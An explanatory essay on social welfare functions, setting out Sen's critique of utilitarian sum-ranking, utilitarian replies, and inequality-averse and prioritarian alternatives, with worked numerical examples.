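# Inequality aversion in social welfare functions and Sen's critique of utilitarianism

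## What is a social welfare function, and what does utilitarianism assume about it?

A social welfare function ranks outcomes for a society from better to worse, using a number for how well off each person is in each outcome. Economists use such functions to compare taxes, health programmes and other policies that help some people and hurt others, and philosophers use them to state exactly what a view about the good society implies. The best-known one comes from utilitarianism, the moral theory that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out in 1789. This function adds up everyone's welfare and ranks outcomes with larger totals higher.

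The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long objected that utilitarianism considers only total welfare and ignores how it is distributed. If two societies have the same total, utilitarianism ranks them as equally good, even if one divides it evenly and the other gives nearly all of it to a few people. Economists and philosophers who share this objection have built social welfare functions with inequality aversion, which rank a more equal distribution of the same total higher. Utilitarians have replied, and the debate has continued for half a century in ethics and in welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges how good outcomes are.

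### Utilities, incomes and two profiles

A social welfare function can be written W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), where n is the number of people and each u is one person's utility. "Utility" and "individual welfare" both mean a number for how well off that person is. The philosopher Broome warns in *Lessons from economics* that economists also use "utility" for a number that merely represents a person's preferences, so that whatever the person prefers has the higher utility by definition. The two numbers rank options differently whenever people prefer something that is bad for them, as a smoker may, or give up their own good for their children's. Broome would say "wellbeing" instead. Most writers on welfare functions have kept "utility", and many of them mean something broad by it. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 1999), for example, counts enjoyment, health,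 length of life, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships, all taken over a whole lifetime.

In a society of two people, Ana and Ben, a profile lists their utilities, Ana's first. In the profile (1, 9), Ana is badly off and Ben is very well off; in (4, 4), they are equally and modestly well off. The utilitarian function is W = u₁ + u₂, which gives 10 for (1, 9) and 8 for (4, 4), so it ranks the unequal profile higher. It ranks (1, 9) and (5, 5) as equally good, since both add up to 10.

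The tie between (1, 9) and (5, 5) already bothered the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. He observed in *Methods of Ethics* that the same quantity of happiness can be divided among the same number of people in many ways, so the utilitarian criterion needs something added to make it complete. A utilitarian could break ties in favour of equality, and so choose (5, 5) over (1, 9), while still ranking outcomes by their sum first. But a tie-breaker can't favour (4, 4) over (1, 9), because their totals differ. Anyone who thinks (4, 4) is better has to give up ranking outcomes by their sum.

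Much applied work instead uses a function of incomes, W(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ), where each y is a person's income, mainly because incomes are far easier to observe than utilities. But income matters to people only through what it does for them, which varies from person to person, and such a function leaves this out. Someone with heavy medical costs may need twice a neighbour's income to live equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* entry points out that equal incomes then stop being an obvious goal, and some income inequality is welcome because it makes up for unequal needs. A function that treats all incomes alike would count that inequality as a loss.

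### Three claims inside utilitarianism

Utilitarianism is more than a formula, and Sen's way of taking it apart has become standard. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe it as a combination of three claims:

- Consequentialism: choose actions by the goodness of the states of affairs that result from them.
- Welfarism: judge how good a state of affairs is by people's utilities in it and by nothing else.
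- Sum-ranking: judge a set of utilities only by its total.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five, even though the result would be better, rejects consequentialism but may still agree that the sum measures how good results are. Anyone who thinks a fair trial or a free press has value beyond its effect on people's welfare rejects welfarism. A person can also be a consequentialist and a welfarist without adding up utilities. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, gives the example of maximin, which judges each state by the utility of its worst-off person. Economists often attribute this rule to the American philosopher John Rawls, although he compared people by their share of "primary goods", such as liberties and income, and not by utility. Maximin ranks (4, 4) above (1, 9) because the worst-off person has 4 in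 the first state and 1 in the second.

A social welfare function W(u₁, …, uₙ) assumes welfarism because utilities are its only inputs. Adding the utilities together also assumes sum-ranking. Consequentialism is a separate assumption, which enters only if a government or person decides always to bring about whatever the function ranks highest. Inequality-averse functions still depend only on utilities but don't simply add them, so they disagree with utilitarianism only about sum-ranking.

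Sen and Williams describe how utilitarianism's claims discard information about people. Welfarism reduces everything one might know about n people to n utility numbers, one per person. Sum-ranking adds these into a single total, which doesn't show who has what. Consequentialism applies the same narrow information to the judgement of actions, rules and institutions. They write that individuals end up counting much as individual petrol tanks count in a study of national petrol consumption. With a fixed number of people, average utility ranks outcomes exactly as the total does, and it holds no more information about how utility is distributed.

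Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, quotes Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick to show that they all took happiness, meaning pleasure and the absence of pain, as their standard, whereas Sen traces to Sidgwick a "modern" version that measures utility by the fulfilment of desires. The correction seems fair about Sidgwick, but it concerns what the utility numbers measure and doesn't affect the three-part structure. Sidgwick's own definition, which Benicourt quotes, includes all three claims when it makes conduct right if it produces "the greatest amount of happiness on the whole".

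Utilitarians today divide their theory in nearly the same way. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, calls the theory aggregative, consequentialist, welfarist and impartial. Impartiality means giving equal weight to everyone's wellbeing, so that (1, 9) and (9, 1) are equally good. Sen's list needs no separate entry for it because an unweighted sum is already impartial. Most of the functions that compete with the sum are impartial too, so equal weight for everyone is not the distinctive virtue that utilitarians sometimes present it as.

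### What a sum needs to know

Adding Ana's 1 to Ben's 9 makes sense only if both numbers are measured in the same unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry distinguishes two kinds of comparison between people that are easy to confuse.

A unit comparison compares the size of one person's gain or loss with the size of another's. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) gives the example of the burning of Rome, where it is not hard to accept that the emperor Nero gained less utility than all the other Romans together lost. A level comparison compares how well off two people are. Most people would agree that a prisoner in solitary confinement is worse off than the guard outside the door, even if they have no idea which of the two would gain more from an extra hour of sunshine.

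The utilitarian sum requires comparing units of utility between people, but not levels. Suppose we reset the zero on Ana's scale by adding 10 to each of her utilities and leave Ben's unchanged. The profile (1, 9) becomes (11, 9), (5, 5) becomes (15, 5), and (4, 4) becomes (14, 4). The totals rise from 10, 10 and 8 to 20, 20 and 18, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same, even though Ana is now ahead of Ben in the first profile instead of far behind. Maximin, which compares levels, ranked (5, 5) highest before the change but now ranks (11, 9) highest. Because the utilitarian ranking doesn't depend on who is worse off, it cannot give that person priority. The sum's indifference to distribution therefore follows from the information it uses.

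For several decades many economists thought that neither kind of comparison had any scientific basis. Lionel Robbins, a British economist, argued in the 1930s that no mind can see into another and that people's feelings have no common measure. Sen finds this history odd, because critics attacked the utilitarians for comparing people at all rather than for neglecting distribution, and giving up the comparisons left economists with less information than Bentham had used. He replies to Robbins that comparisons can be partial. The judgement about Nero does not require an exact scale for every Roman, and rough comparisons are often enough to settle a practical question. Theorems in social choice theory establish exactly which comparisons each kind of function requires.

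### The Pareto principle

Economists who gave up comparing welfare between people fell back on a single criterion, the Pareto principle, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. It holds that an outcome is better if someone is better off and no one is worse off. It ranks (2, 9) above (1, 9), and (5, 5) above (4, 4). It cannot rank (1, 9) against (4, 4), because moving from the first to the second helps Ana and hurts Ben. Nearly every policy makes someone worse off, so the principle alone cannot settle most of the questions governments face.

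The Pareto principle is more useful as one requirement among several. The utilitarian sum satisfies it, since raising one number while the others stay the same raises the total. Most inequality-averse functions satisfy it too, which limits how much they can value equality. The profile (1, 1) is perfectly equal, but any function that obeys the Pareto principle ranks it below (1, 9), because moving from (1, 9) to (1, 1) makes Ben worse off without helping Ana. Utilitarians and their welfarist critics therefore disagree only about cases where some people gain and others lose. Sen and Williams, who reject welfarism, argue that even this mild principle can conflict with people's rights.

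### Why a sum of utilities favours equal incomes

Utilitarians have always cared about poverty because of diminishing marginal utility. Marginal utility is the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of income, and it shrinks as income grows, so a hundred pounds matters more to a cleaner than to a banker. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Arthur Pigou, the Cambridge economist who founded welfare economics, concluded that moving income from a richer to a poorer person "of similar temperament" raises total welfare. Pigou also noted that welfare depends on the income people consume, and that the rich save more. Somebody with twenty times a poor person's income may consume only about five times as much, so the gap in welfare is smaller than the gap in incomes suggests.

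Suppose Ana and Ben each have utility equal to the square root of their income, so their marginal utility diminishes as income rises. If Ana's income is 1 and Ben's is 81, their utility profile is (1, 9).

| Incomes (Ana, Ben) | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Total income | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 81) | (1, 9) | 82 | 10 |
| (41, 41) | (6.4, 6.4) | 82 | 12.8 |
| (25, 25) | (5, 5) | 50 | 10 |
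| (16, 16) | (4, 4) | 32 | 8 |

Starting from the top row, moving one unit of income from Ben to Ana raises her utility by about 0.41 and lowers his by about 0.06, so the total rises. Further transfers keep raising the total until they have 41 each. A Pigou–Dalton transfer, named after Pigou and the British economist Hugh Dalton, is a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one that does not reverse who is better off. When everyone has the same curved utility function, every Pigou–Dalton transfer of income raises the utilitarian sum.

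Unlike income, utility can't be handed from one person to another, so a "transfer of utility" is a comparison between two profiles in which one person's utility is lower and another's is higher by the same amount. Going from (1, 9) to (5, 5) transfers 4 units of utility from Ben to Ana. In income terms, Ben gives up 56 and Ana receives 24, so 32 is lost. Both profiles sum to 10, so utilitarianism ranks them equally. Broome defines equality as valuable when the Pigou–Dalton condition holds for wellbeing, meaning that a transfer of wellbeing that narrows the gap must make the distribution better. The utilitarian sum never meets this condition, because a transfer of utility doesn't change the total.

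The same function can therefore look strongly egalitarian or not egalitarian at all, depending on whether one measures incomes or utilities. The utilitarian in this example would give up 32 of the 82 units of income, or 39 per cent, to make Ana's and Ben's incomes equal, but would not give up any total utility to make their utilities equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on normative economics mentions a common measure of income inequality based on this sort of sacrifice, and it calls the label "ethical" a misnomer when the underlying function is a sum of identical curved utilities. The 39 per cent reflects how Ana and Ben respond to money, and it would fall to zero if each extra unit of income did them the same good.

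Two people can therefore agree on a tax rate and disagree about equality. One may favour redistribution only because poor people benefit more from extra money, the other because they think gaps in welfare are bad in themselves, and data on incomes and taxes alone will not show which motive someone has. Economists who study taxation had generally supposed that the two motives, represented by the curve in people's utility and a curve in the social welfare function, play symmetric roles in the case for redistribution, but Kaplow (2010), in *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income*, finds that they do not.

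The utilitarian case for equal incomes also depends on people being, in Pigou's phrase, "of similar temperament". Sen illustrates this with the division of a cake of fixed size. Total utility is highest when an extra crumb would add the same utility for each person. (If dividing the cake more evenly also shrinks it, for instance because high taxes discourage work, transfers should stop earlier, when the gainers' marginal gain equals the losers' marginal loss including the shrinkage.) If everyone turns cake into utility in the same way, marginal utilities are equal when the slices are equal, and everyone ends up with the same total utility. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity". But people differ in health, needs and how easily they enjoy things, so the division that maximises the sum can leave some of them much worse off than others.

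## What is Sen's objection to adding up utilities, and how do utilitarians answer it?

Dividing income equally maximises total utility only if everyone converts income into utility in the same way. Sen's best-known objection to utilitarianism concerns two people who convert it differently, one of whom is worse off because of a disability. A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between them would give the disabled person less. Sen gave this example in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) and defended it in his 1979 lecture.

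Sen grants for the sake of argument that only utility matters, so the example is an objection to sum-ranking alone. He also doubts that only utility matters, and later proposed judging lives by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

### The disabled person and the pleasure-wizard

Suppose Ana has a disability and gets half as much utility as Ben from any given income. Sen calls someone in Ben's position a "pleasure-wizard". Let Ana's utility be √y and Ben's 2√y, where y is the person's own income, and suppose they have 100 units of income to divide. As with the cake, total utility is highest when marginal utilities are equal. Ana's marginal utility is 1/(2√y) and Ben's is 1/√y, twice as large at the same income. They are equal only when Ben has four times Ana's income, so Ana gets 20 and Ben gets 80.

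| Division | Incomes (Ana, Ben) | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | (50, 50) | (7.1, 14.1) | 21.2 |
| Highest total utility | (20, 80) | (4.5, 17.9) | 22.4 |
| Equal utilities | (80, 20) | (8.9, 8.9) | 17.9 |

Starting from equal incomes, the utilitarian moves 30 units from Ana to Ben. Ana loses 2.6 in utility and Ben gains a little over 3.7, so the total rises. Ana is then, in Sen's words, "doubly worse off", because she gets less utility than Ben from the same income and also has less income. Maximin would choose the bottom row, which reverses the utilitarian division.

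The more severe Ana's disadvantage is, the less income the utilitarian also gives her. If she gets a fraction m of the utility Ben gets from any given income, her share under these square-root functions is m²/(1 + m²). That is a fifth of the income when m is one half, a tenth when m is one third, and about a hundredth when m is one tenth.

Sen notes that disabled people need not fare this way, because someone can have low total utility and still gain a great deal from extra income. Suppose Ana's disability means that she must spend 20 units on care and equipment, and that she and Ben each get utility √y from whatever income y they have left. The utilitarian now gives Ana 60 and Ben 40, and both end up with a utility of 6.3. Suppose instead that Ana has chronic pain that lowers her utility by 3 whatever her income, so that her utility is √y − 3 and Ben's is √y. An extra unit of income then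 adds the same utility for each of them when their incomes are equal. The utilitarian therefore gives each of them 50, as if Ana had no pain, which leaves her with a utility of 4.1 and Ben with 7.1.

Maximising the sum of utilities can give a disabled person more income than others, the same income or less, depending on how the disability affects the value of extra money. Sen objects that utilitarianism does not rule out the last case, which makes the disadvantage worse. If Ana is worse off than others under an equal division and would also gain less from extra income, maximising the sum means taking income from her.

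### The Weak Equity Axiom

Sen turned the example into a formal requirement, the Weak Equity Axiom. He stated it for what he called the pure distribution problem, dividing a fixed income among people whose utility depends only on their own share and rises at a diminishing rate. In *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, Gilardone traces the axiom to Sen's reading of Rawls, who had made the position of the worst-off central to justice.

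The axiom applies when one person would be worse off than another at every level of income they might both have. In *Rawls versus Bentham* (1974), Sen requires that the best division of income then give the worse-off person at least as much as the other. His stricter 1973 version required that the worse-off person get more. If chronic pain makes either Ana or Ben the worse-off person in this sense, giving them equal incomes satisfies the 1974 version but violates the 1973 one.

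The utilitarian sum violates both. Sen's proof generalises the division between Ana and Ben. Let Ben's utility from income y be U(y), which is always positive, and let Ana's be mU(y), with m between 0 and 1, so that Ana is worse off than Ben at any given income. Ben's marginal utility is U′(y).

1. At the division with the highest total, marginal utilities are equal: U′(Ben's income) = m × U′(Ana's income).
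2. Since m is less than 1, U′(Ben's income) is smaller than U′(Ana's income).
3. U′ falls as income rises, so Ben's income must be larger than Ana's.

The axiom forbids this. The proof needs only one kind of utility function for which maximizing the sum violates the axiom, and it does not show how common that kind is among real people.

James Griffin, a philosopher at Oxford, criticised the axiom in a 1978 paper, and Sen accepted the criticism in a note to his lecture the following year. The axiom puts the worse-off person's claim ahead of that of the person who would gain more, even if the worse-off person would gain almost nothing from the money. Sen calls this requirement "unnecessarily demanding" as a ground for rejecting utilitarianism, since any rule that gives some weight to both claims already departs from adding up utilities.

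Someone can reject utilitarianism without accepting Sen's Weak Equity Axiom, for example by favoring a rule that adds up the square roots of people's utilities instead of the utilities themselves. This rule gives somewhat more weight to gains for badly off people. In the original example, it gives Ana about 39 units and Ben about 61. That is much more than the 20 Ana gets under the utilitarian sum, but still less than Ben gets, so the rule breaks both versions of the axiom.

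### Levels and differences

In the 1974 paper, Sen also asked whether maximin does any better, and tested the rules against two further axioms. The Symmetry Preference Axiom counts every Pigou–Dalton transfer of income between people with the same utility function as an improvement. The Joint Transfer Axiom requires at least one case in which a large transfer from a rich person to a poor one makes things better even though the poor person also receives a small amount from someone slightly poorer.

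Suppose three people with the same utility function have incomes of 10, 12 and 78. Moving 33 units from the richest to the middle person gives 10, 45 and 45. The Symmetry Preference Axiom ranks this above the original division. Maximin ranks the two as equally good, because the poorest person has 10 in both. Now suppose the middle person instead receives 30 from the richest and 1 from the poorest, so the incomes become 9, 43 and 48. Maximin ranks this below the original, and so does leximin, which breaks maximin's ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Leximin would reject the change even if the poorest person lost only a thousandth of a unit.

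| Requirement | Utilitarian sum | Maximin | Leximin | Lowest Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Equity (1974 version) | violates | satisfies | satisfies | satisfies |
| Symmetry Preference | satisfies | violates | satisfies | satisfies |
| Joint Transfer | satisfies | violates | violates | satisfies |

The last column gives Sen's proof that some rule can meet all three requirements. His rule chooses the division with the lowest Gini coefficient, which measures income inequality from the average gap between pairs of people. This is the same as maximising a sum of incomes in which poorer people's incomes carry larger weights. The result is somewhat limited, as Sen partly acknowledges, because the Gini coefficient depends only on incomes, so the rule divides income equally whatever anyone's needs are. Ana and Ben would get 50 each even in the version of the example where Ana has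 to spend 20 on care. Sen notes that the rule fails the stricter 1973 form of the axiom, which would require some response to the disability.

His criticism of utilitarianism and maximin has lasted better than this alternative. A utilitarian approves a transfer of income whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses. A follower of maximin approves it whenever the recipient is the worst-off person and gains at all, however much the giver loses. The first considers only differences in welfare and the second only levels, but Sen thought that people who make judgements about distribution normally care about both. He ended the paper by saying that a more complete theory had yet to emerge.

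### Equal incomes for similar people

Sen says we can criticise a moral principle by showing that it gives an unacceptable result in a particular case, or that it conflicts with another principle that seems more fundamental. He makes both kinds of criticism of utilitarianism, and utilitarians have answered both.

The oldest utilitarian answer is that marginal utility diminishes, so maximising the sum of utilities favours equal incomes among people who are alike. Sen attributes that result to luck, calling it "the marginal tail wagging the total dog", because utilitarians aim only to equalise the value of each person's last unit of income.

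Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, defends the older answer, diminishing marginal utility, with newer evidence. An extra $500 would make no noticeable difference to Jeff Bezos, would buy a professor a nicer conference trip, and would roughly double the yearly income of a factory worker in Bangladesh. Surveys of life satisfaction and studies of health both find that the benefits of income shrink as income grows. Venkatesh adds that people also suffer from being poorer than those around them, through stress, low status and domination by the rich, and that they seem to suffer more from this than the rich gain by being ahead. Redistribution could then raise total welfare even if it left everybody with less money. Some comparisons between countries find higher life satisfaction in more unequal countries, some find lower, and some find no relation, which Venkatesh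 attributes partly to national differences in how people answer surveys. Karelis (2008), in *Distributive Justice and the Public Good*, argues against the assumption of diminishing marginal utility.

If the evidence is broadly right, it answers the complaint that utilitarians don't care how wealth is divided, but it doesn't resolve the disability example. Averages over many people show that the utility curve usually bends. Ana's curve bends too, but it is lower and flatter than Ben's at every income. Not all utilitarians have seen such differences as a problem. Venkatesh quotes the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who thought people's capacities for happiness differed so much that utilitarianism justified privileges "of birth, of talent and of the male sex". Venkatesh believes that the data undermine Edgeworth. They probably do for his claim about whole classes and sexes, but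 they are much weaker evidence about individuals with particular illnesses.

Venkatesh concedes that utilitarians are indifferent to how a fixed total of well-being is spread, and argues that people who care about equality should be indifferent too. He imagines a rich and powerful man whose migraines leave him worse off overall than the woman who cleans his office. She has a thousandth of his wealth, and racial and gender discrimination restricts her opportunities, but she is healthy and has a happy family. Anyone who wants to equalise well-being has a reason to cut her wages and let him keep the difference. Most people would find that repugnant, and Venkatesh infers that their concern for equality is not about well-being.

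The case is evidence against a simple wish to equalise welfare. But it helps utilitarians less than it seems to, because they could recommend the same transfer. If the cleaner's lost wages paid for a treatment that ended the man's migraines, and he gained more than she lost, taking the money from her would increase total utility. The repugnance seems to come from the man's power over her and from the initial distribution of wealth. A welfare function of any shape leaves these out, except through their effects on someone's utility.

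### Equal weight for equal interests

Another utilitarian answer appeals to a basic principle rather than to examples. Richard Hare, a British moral philosopher, argued that moral judgements must give equal weight to the equal interests of everyone they affect, and that this leads to utilitarianism. John Harsanyi, an economist who also tried to derive the utilitarian sum from the theory of rational choice under risk, made a similar point against Sen by name, arguing that only utilitarianism avoids "unfair discrimination" between people whose needs are equally urgent. Giving more weight to a gain of 1 for Ana than to a gain of 1 for Ben means treating Ben's interests as less important.

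Sen replies that "equal interests" can mean two things once people differ. At the utilitarian division of 20 and 80, one more unit of income would add 0.11 to either Ana's or Ben's utility, so the utilitarian treats their interests in the next unit equally. But Ana's utility is 4.5 and Ben's is 17.9, so the division serves their overall interests very unequally. The two meanings coincide when people are identical, but for Ana and Ben we have to choose one, and the principle of equal weight doesn't determine which.

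Hare and Harsanyi could insist that interests are always interests in gaining something, so only the size of the gain matters. The principle would then yield utilitarianism, but only because the disputed claim had been built into it. Giving extra weight to the badly off can also be impartial, since Ben would get the same priority if he were the one at 4.5.

Sen also considers scaling each person's utility so that equal marginal utility means equal moral importance, which makes utilitarianism almost impossible to deny. Suppose we think that Ana should have 80 and Ben 20. If we multiply Ana's utility by 4, it becomes 4√y against Ben's 2√y, and the division that maximises the new sum is 80 to 20. We could choose a multiplier that makes the utilitarian division any split in which both receive something.

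Sen writes that this version of utilitarianism is uncontroversial "mainly because it says so little". The new numbers no longer describe how well off people are. At equal incomes of 50, Ana's utility is now 28.3 and Ben's 14.1, though she is still worse off. Traditional utilitarians meant utility as a description of people's lives, and the disability example uses the word in the same sense. Sen explains that anyone who answers that Ana's income must "really" have a higher marginal utility, because helping her matters more, has changed what utility means.

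### Helping the person who benefits most

Some utilitarians accept Sen's description of the case but deny that the result is unfair. *Nussbaum* (Stein, 2009), an essay on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's theory of justice, states the principle that when two people have a claim on the same resource, it should go to the one whose welfare would rise more. Defenders of this principle say that critics exaggerate how often disabled people gain less from resources than others do. Where disability brings extra costs, maximizing total utility directs extra money to disabled people until they no longer gain more from it than others would. Ana gets extra money because she needs 20 units for care, whereas a rule of equal incomes would give her nothing extra.

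The utilitarians' case is strongest when they point to what absolute priority for the worse-off can require. Nussbaum holds that society must bring every citizen up to a threshold in a list of central capabilities. Stein objects that some people could not reach the threshold even with all of society's resources, though more could always be done for them. The square-root example shows how large such demands can become. Suppose Ana gets a tenth of the utility Ben gets from any given income. Equal incomes give her a utility of 1.4 and him 14.1. Equalising their utilities at 2.0 would require giving Ana 99 of the 100 units of income, which would raise her utility by about 0.6 and lower Ben's by about 12.

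Few people would want that, so Sen's concession to Griffin matters here. Stein reserves the word "egalitarian" for theories that give the worse-off absolute priority within some range, and treats prioritarianism, which gives them extra but limited weight, as a compromise with utilitarianism. The threshold problem counts against absolute priority. In the same example, the utilitarian would give Ana 1 unit and Ben 99, and someone can reject both extremes by giving some weight to how badly off Ana is and some to how little she gains. To answer that person, a utilitarian has to defend giving no weight to how badly off she is. Sen agrees that Ben's larger gain is a reason to help him. The two sides disagree about whether it is the only reason that counts, and Stein's principle assumes that it is.

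### Do people misjudge utility?

The remaining reply is that the intuition may be mistaken. People may recoil from unequal distributions of utility because they think of utility as if it were money. Greene and Baron tested this in two studies in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility* (2001). Participants judged how desirable various distributions of life expectancy or money were. They also rated how good each outcome would be for the individual, which gave a utility rating for each number of years or dollars. In addition, they judged distributions that listed these ratings in place of the years or dollars.

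Participants cared less about changes at the high end of the scale when it measured years or dollars, as diminishing marginal utility predicts. They did so to an equivalent degree with utility ratings, although those ratings already reflected the diminishing value of years and dollars. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their income. Raising an income from 25 to 36 then adds 1 to utility (from 5 to 6), and so does raising an income from 100 to 121 (from 10 to 11). The richer person needs 21 units of income for the same gain that the poorer person gets from 11, so the utility numbers already account for money doing less for the rich. Someone who still thinks that going from 5 to 6 is better than going from 10 to 11 seems to be mistakenly counting this effect twice.

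Greene and Baron conclude that people overextend a sensible rule of thumb, and that this may explain one classic objection to utilitarianism. In one of their experiments, which used gambles, people were averse to risk in utility as well as in money. This supports their explanation because the same pattern appears even when people aren't comparing one person's share with another's.

But participants who thought that benefits matter more to society when they go to badly off people would have given the same answers about distributions. The finding that people discount high utilities does not show that they are wrong to do so, unless one already accepts that the sum is right. Economists construct a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale so that a person's choices among lotteries maximise expected utility, which means nobody can be averse to risk in utility on that scale. Participants who showed such aversion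 in the gambles were either inconsistent or had rated outcomes on a different kind of scale. People might well feel that going from 80 to 90 on a rating scale is a smaller improvement than going from 20 to 30. If so, the ratings don't measure utility in equal units, and a utilitarian shouldn't add them up either.

MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) use the same idea to defend the sum in *The Equality Objection*, another chapter of the online textbook on utilitarianism. They compare 1,000 people who all have a well-being of 45 with a population in which 500 have 80 and 500 have 20. The sum favours the unequal population, by 50,000 to 45,000, but many people's intuitions favour the equal one. They cite Greene's suggestion that people are used to counting things, such as apples or money, and so imagine quantities of stuff when they try to imagine quantities of experience. They then convert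 the example into money, as a choice between $13,500 for everyone and a split in which half get $10,000 and half get $50,000. They think the unequal option no longer looks obviously wrong when put this way.

The conversion depends heavily on how quickly the value of an extra dollar is assumed to fall as income rises. Economists commonly assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If $10,000 gives 20 and $50,000 gives 80, an income that gives 45 is then $10,000 × 5^(25/60), or about $19,600. To get $13,500, the value of an extra dollar would have to fall much faster. Choosing between the unequal split and $19,600 for everyone is harder than it was with $13,500, and some of the intuition in favour of equality may well remain. The conversion also assumes that everyone gets the same well-being from the same income, which Ana and Ben do not.

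*The Equality Objection* adds that well-being cannot have diminishing value, because a unit of it is by definition equally valuable to the person who receives it, however well off that person already is. Sen can accept this, because the definition covers only what a unit is worth to the person who gets it. He is asking how much the unit should count when society has to choose between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben.

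A utilitarian could still extend the psychological explanation to the disability example. In ordinary life disabled people often have pressing uses for extra money, so people may carry that expectation into an example that rules it out, and sense an injustice that belongs to the ordinary cases. Greene and Baron did not test this, but it is a reasonable worry about how far to rely on one imaginary case. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, conclude that psychology can cast doubt on some intuitive arguments against utilitarianism but cannot show that utilitarianism is correct.

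Utilitarians who take this line therefore need an independent argument for adding utilities, and Baron (1996) offers one in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*. He asks which moral norms people would endorse if they had no prior moral commitments, and answers that they would endorse norms that satisfy everyone's nonmoral goals. Setting prior commitments aside keeps intuitions about fairness from deciding the matter. But when Ana's and Ben's goals compete for the same 100 units, people still need a rule for weighing one person's goals against another's, and the aim of satisfying everyone's goals does not by itself imply that they should add utilities.

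## How does an additive function give extra weight to the worse off?

A social welfare function can take account both of how badly off Ana is and of how much Ben would gain, and still work by addition. Instead of adding utilities, it adds a number that rises with utility at a diminishing rate. One example is the rule that adds the square roots of utilities, which gave Ana 39 of the 100 units of income in the disability example. The general form is

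W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g is an increasing function. Blackorby and colleagues call this generalised utilitarianism. Ordinary utilitarianism is the case in which the graph of g is a straight line. If the slope of the graph keeps falling as utility rises, g is concave, and W ranks a more equal spread of the same total higher. Many philosophers who defend such functions are prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

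If g is the square root, the profile (1, 9) scores 1 + 3 = 4 and (5, 5) scores 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47, so the two no longer tie. The profile (4, 4) also scores 2 + 2 = 4, although its total utility is 2 lower than that of (1, 9).

Every Pigou–Dalton transfer of utility now counts as an improvement. Suppose Ben's utility falls from 9 to 8 and Ana's rises from 1 to 2. Ana's square root rises by 0.41 and Ben's falls by 0.17, because Ana's change happens on a lower, steeper part of the curve. If a transfer does not reverse who is better off, the recipient's entire gain lies lower on the curve than the giver's entire loss. With a concave g, the gain in W is therefore always larger than the loss.

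The curvature of g expresses a moral judgement about how much a unit of utility should count and is separate from the curve that relates people's utility to their income.

### When the choice of curve matters

Many functions are concave, and they often agree about which profile is better. The British economist Anthony Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, worked out when they do so for incomes. His test uses the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income held by the poorest tenth, the poorest fifth and so on. If two distributions have the same mean, all concave functions rank them the same way exactly when their Lorenz curves do not cross. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* that a series of Pigou–Dalton transfers of income then leads from the lower curve to the higher one.

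The mathematics is the same for utilities. Compare (2, 5, 11) with (3, 3, 12), which both add up to 18. The worst-off person has more in the second profile, but the two worst-off people together have 7 in the first and only 6 in the second, so the Lorenz curves cross. Adding square roots gives 6.97 for the first profile and 6.93 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Adding −1/u, which bends more sharply, gives −0.79 and −0.75, so the second ranks higher. Crossing Lorenz curves are common in income data, and when Atkinson compared countries, their ranking depended heavily on how much inequality aversion he assumed. Anyone who wants a complete ranking has to choose a particular function to apply to utilities.

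### Two families of curves

The power family uses g(u) = u^(1−α)/(1−α), where α is the degree of inequality aversion over utilities. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the family uses the logarithm of u instead. Dividing by 1 − α keeps g increasing when α is above 1. At α = 2, for example, u^(1−α) is 1/u, which falls as u rises, but dividing it by −1 gives −1/u, which rises.

For every member of the family, including the logarithm, the slope of g is u^(−α), which is the weight on a small gain for someone with utility u. In the profile (1, 9), at α = 0, a small gain for Ana counts the same as an equal gain for Ben. It counts three times as much at α = 0.5, nine times as much at α = 1 and 81 times as much at α = 2.

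The function is the utilitarian sum when α = 0. As α grows, the ranking approaches maximin, because the worst-off person's weight becomes far larger than anyone else's. At α = 10, a small gain for Ana counts about 3.5 billion times as much as the same gain for Ben. When maximin would leave a tie, a very high α favors the outcome that is better for the next worst-off person, as leximin does.

The exponential family, also called the Kolm–Pollak family after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, uses g(u) = −e^(−κu), where κ is its degree of inequality aversion. The weight on a small gain is proportional to e^(−κu), so the comparison between two people depends on the gap between their utilities, not their ratio. A small gain for Ana counts e^(8κ) times as much as one for Ben whether their utilities are 1 and 9 or 101 and 109, because the gap is 8 in both cases. This family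 also approaches the sum as κ falls towards zero and maximin as κ grows. It can handle negative utilities, which the power formula cannot, but the two families require different assumptions about how utility is measured.

### The equally distributed equivalent

The value of W is hard to interpret. The profile (1, 9) scores 4 with square roots and −1.11 at α = 2, and neither number describes how well off anyone is. Economists therefore convert W into the equally distributed equivalent, the utility level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For an additive function, this is the utility whose g equals the average of g(u) over everyone.

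| α | Equivalent of (1, 9) | Result | Loss relative to the average of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | average, (1 + 9)/2 | 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | square of the average square root, ((1 + 3)/2)² | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | geometric mean, √(1 × 9) | 3 | 40% |
| 2 | harmonic mean, 2/(1 + 1/9) | 1.8 | 64% |
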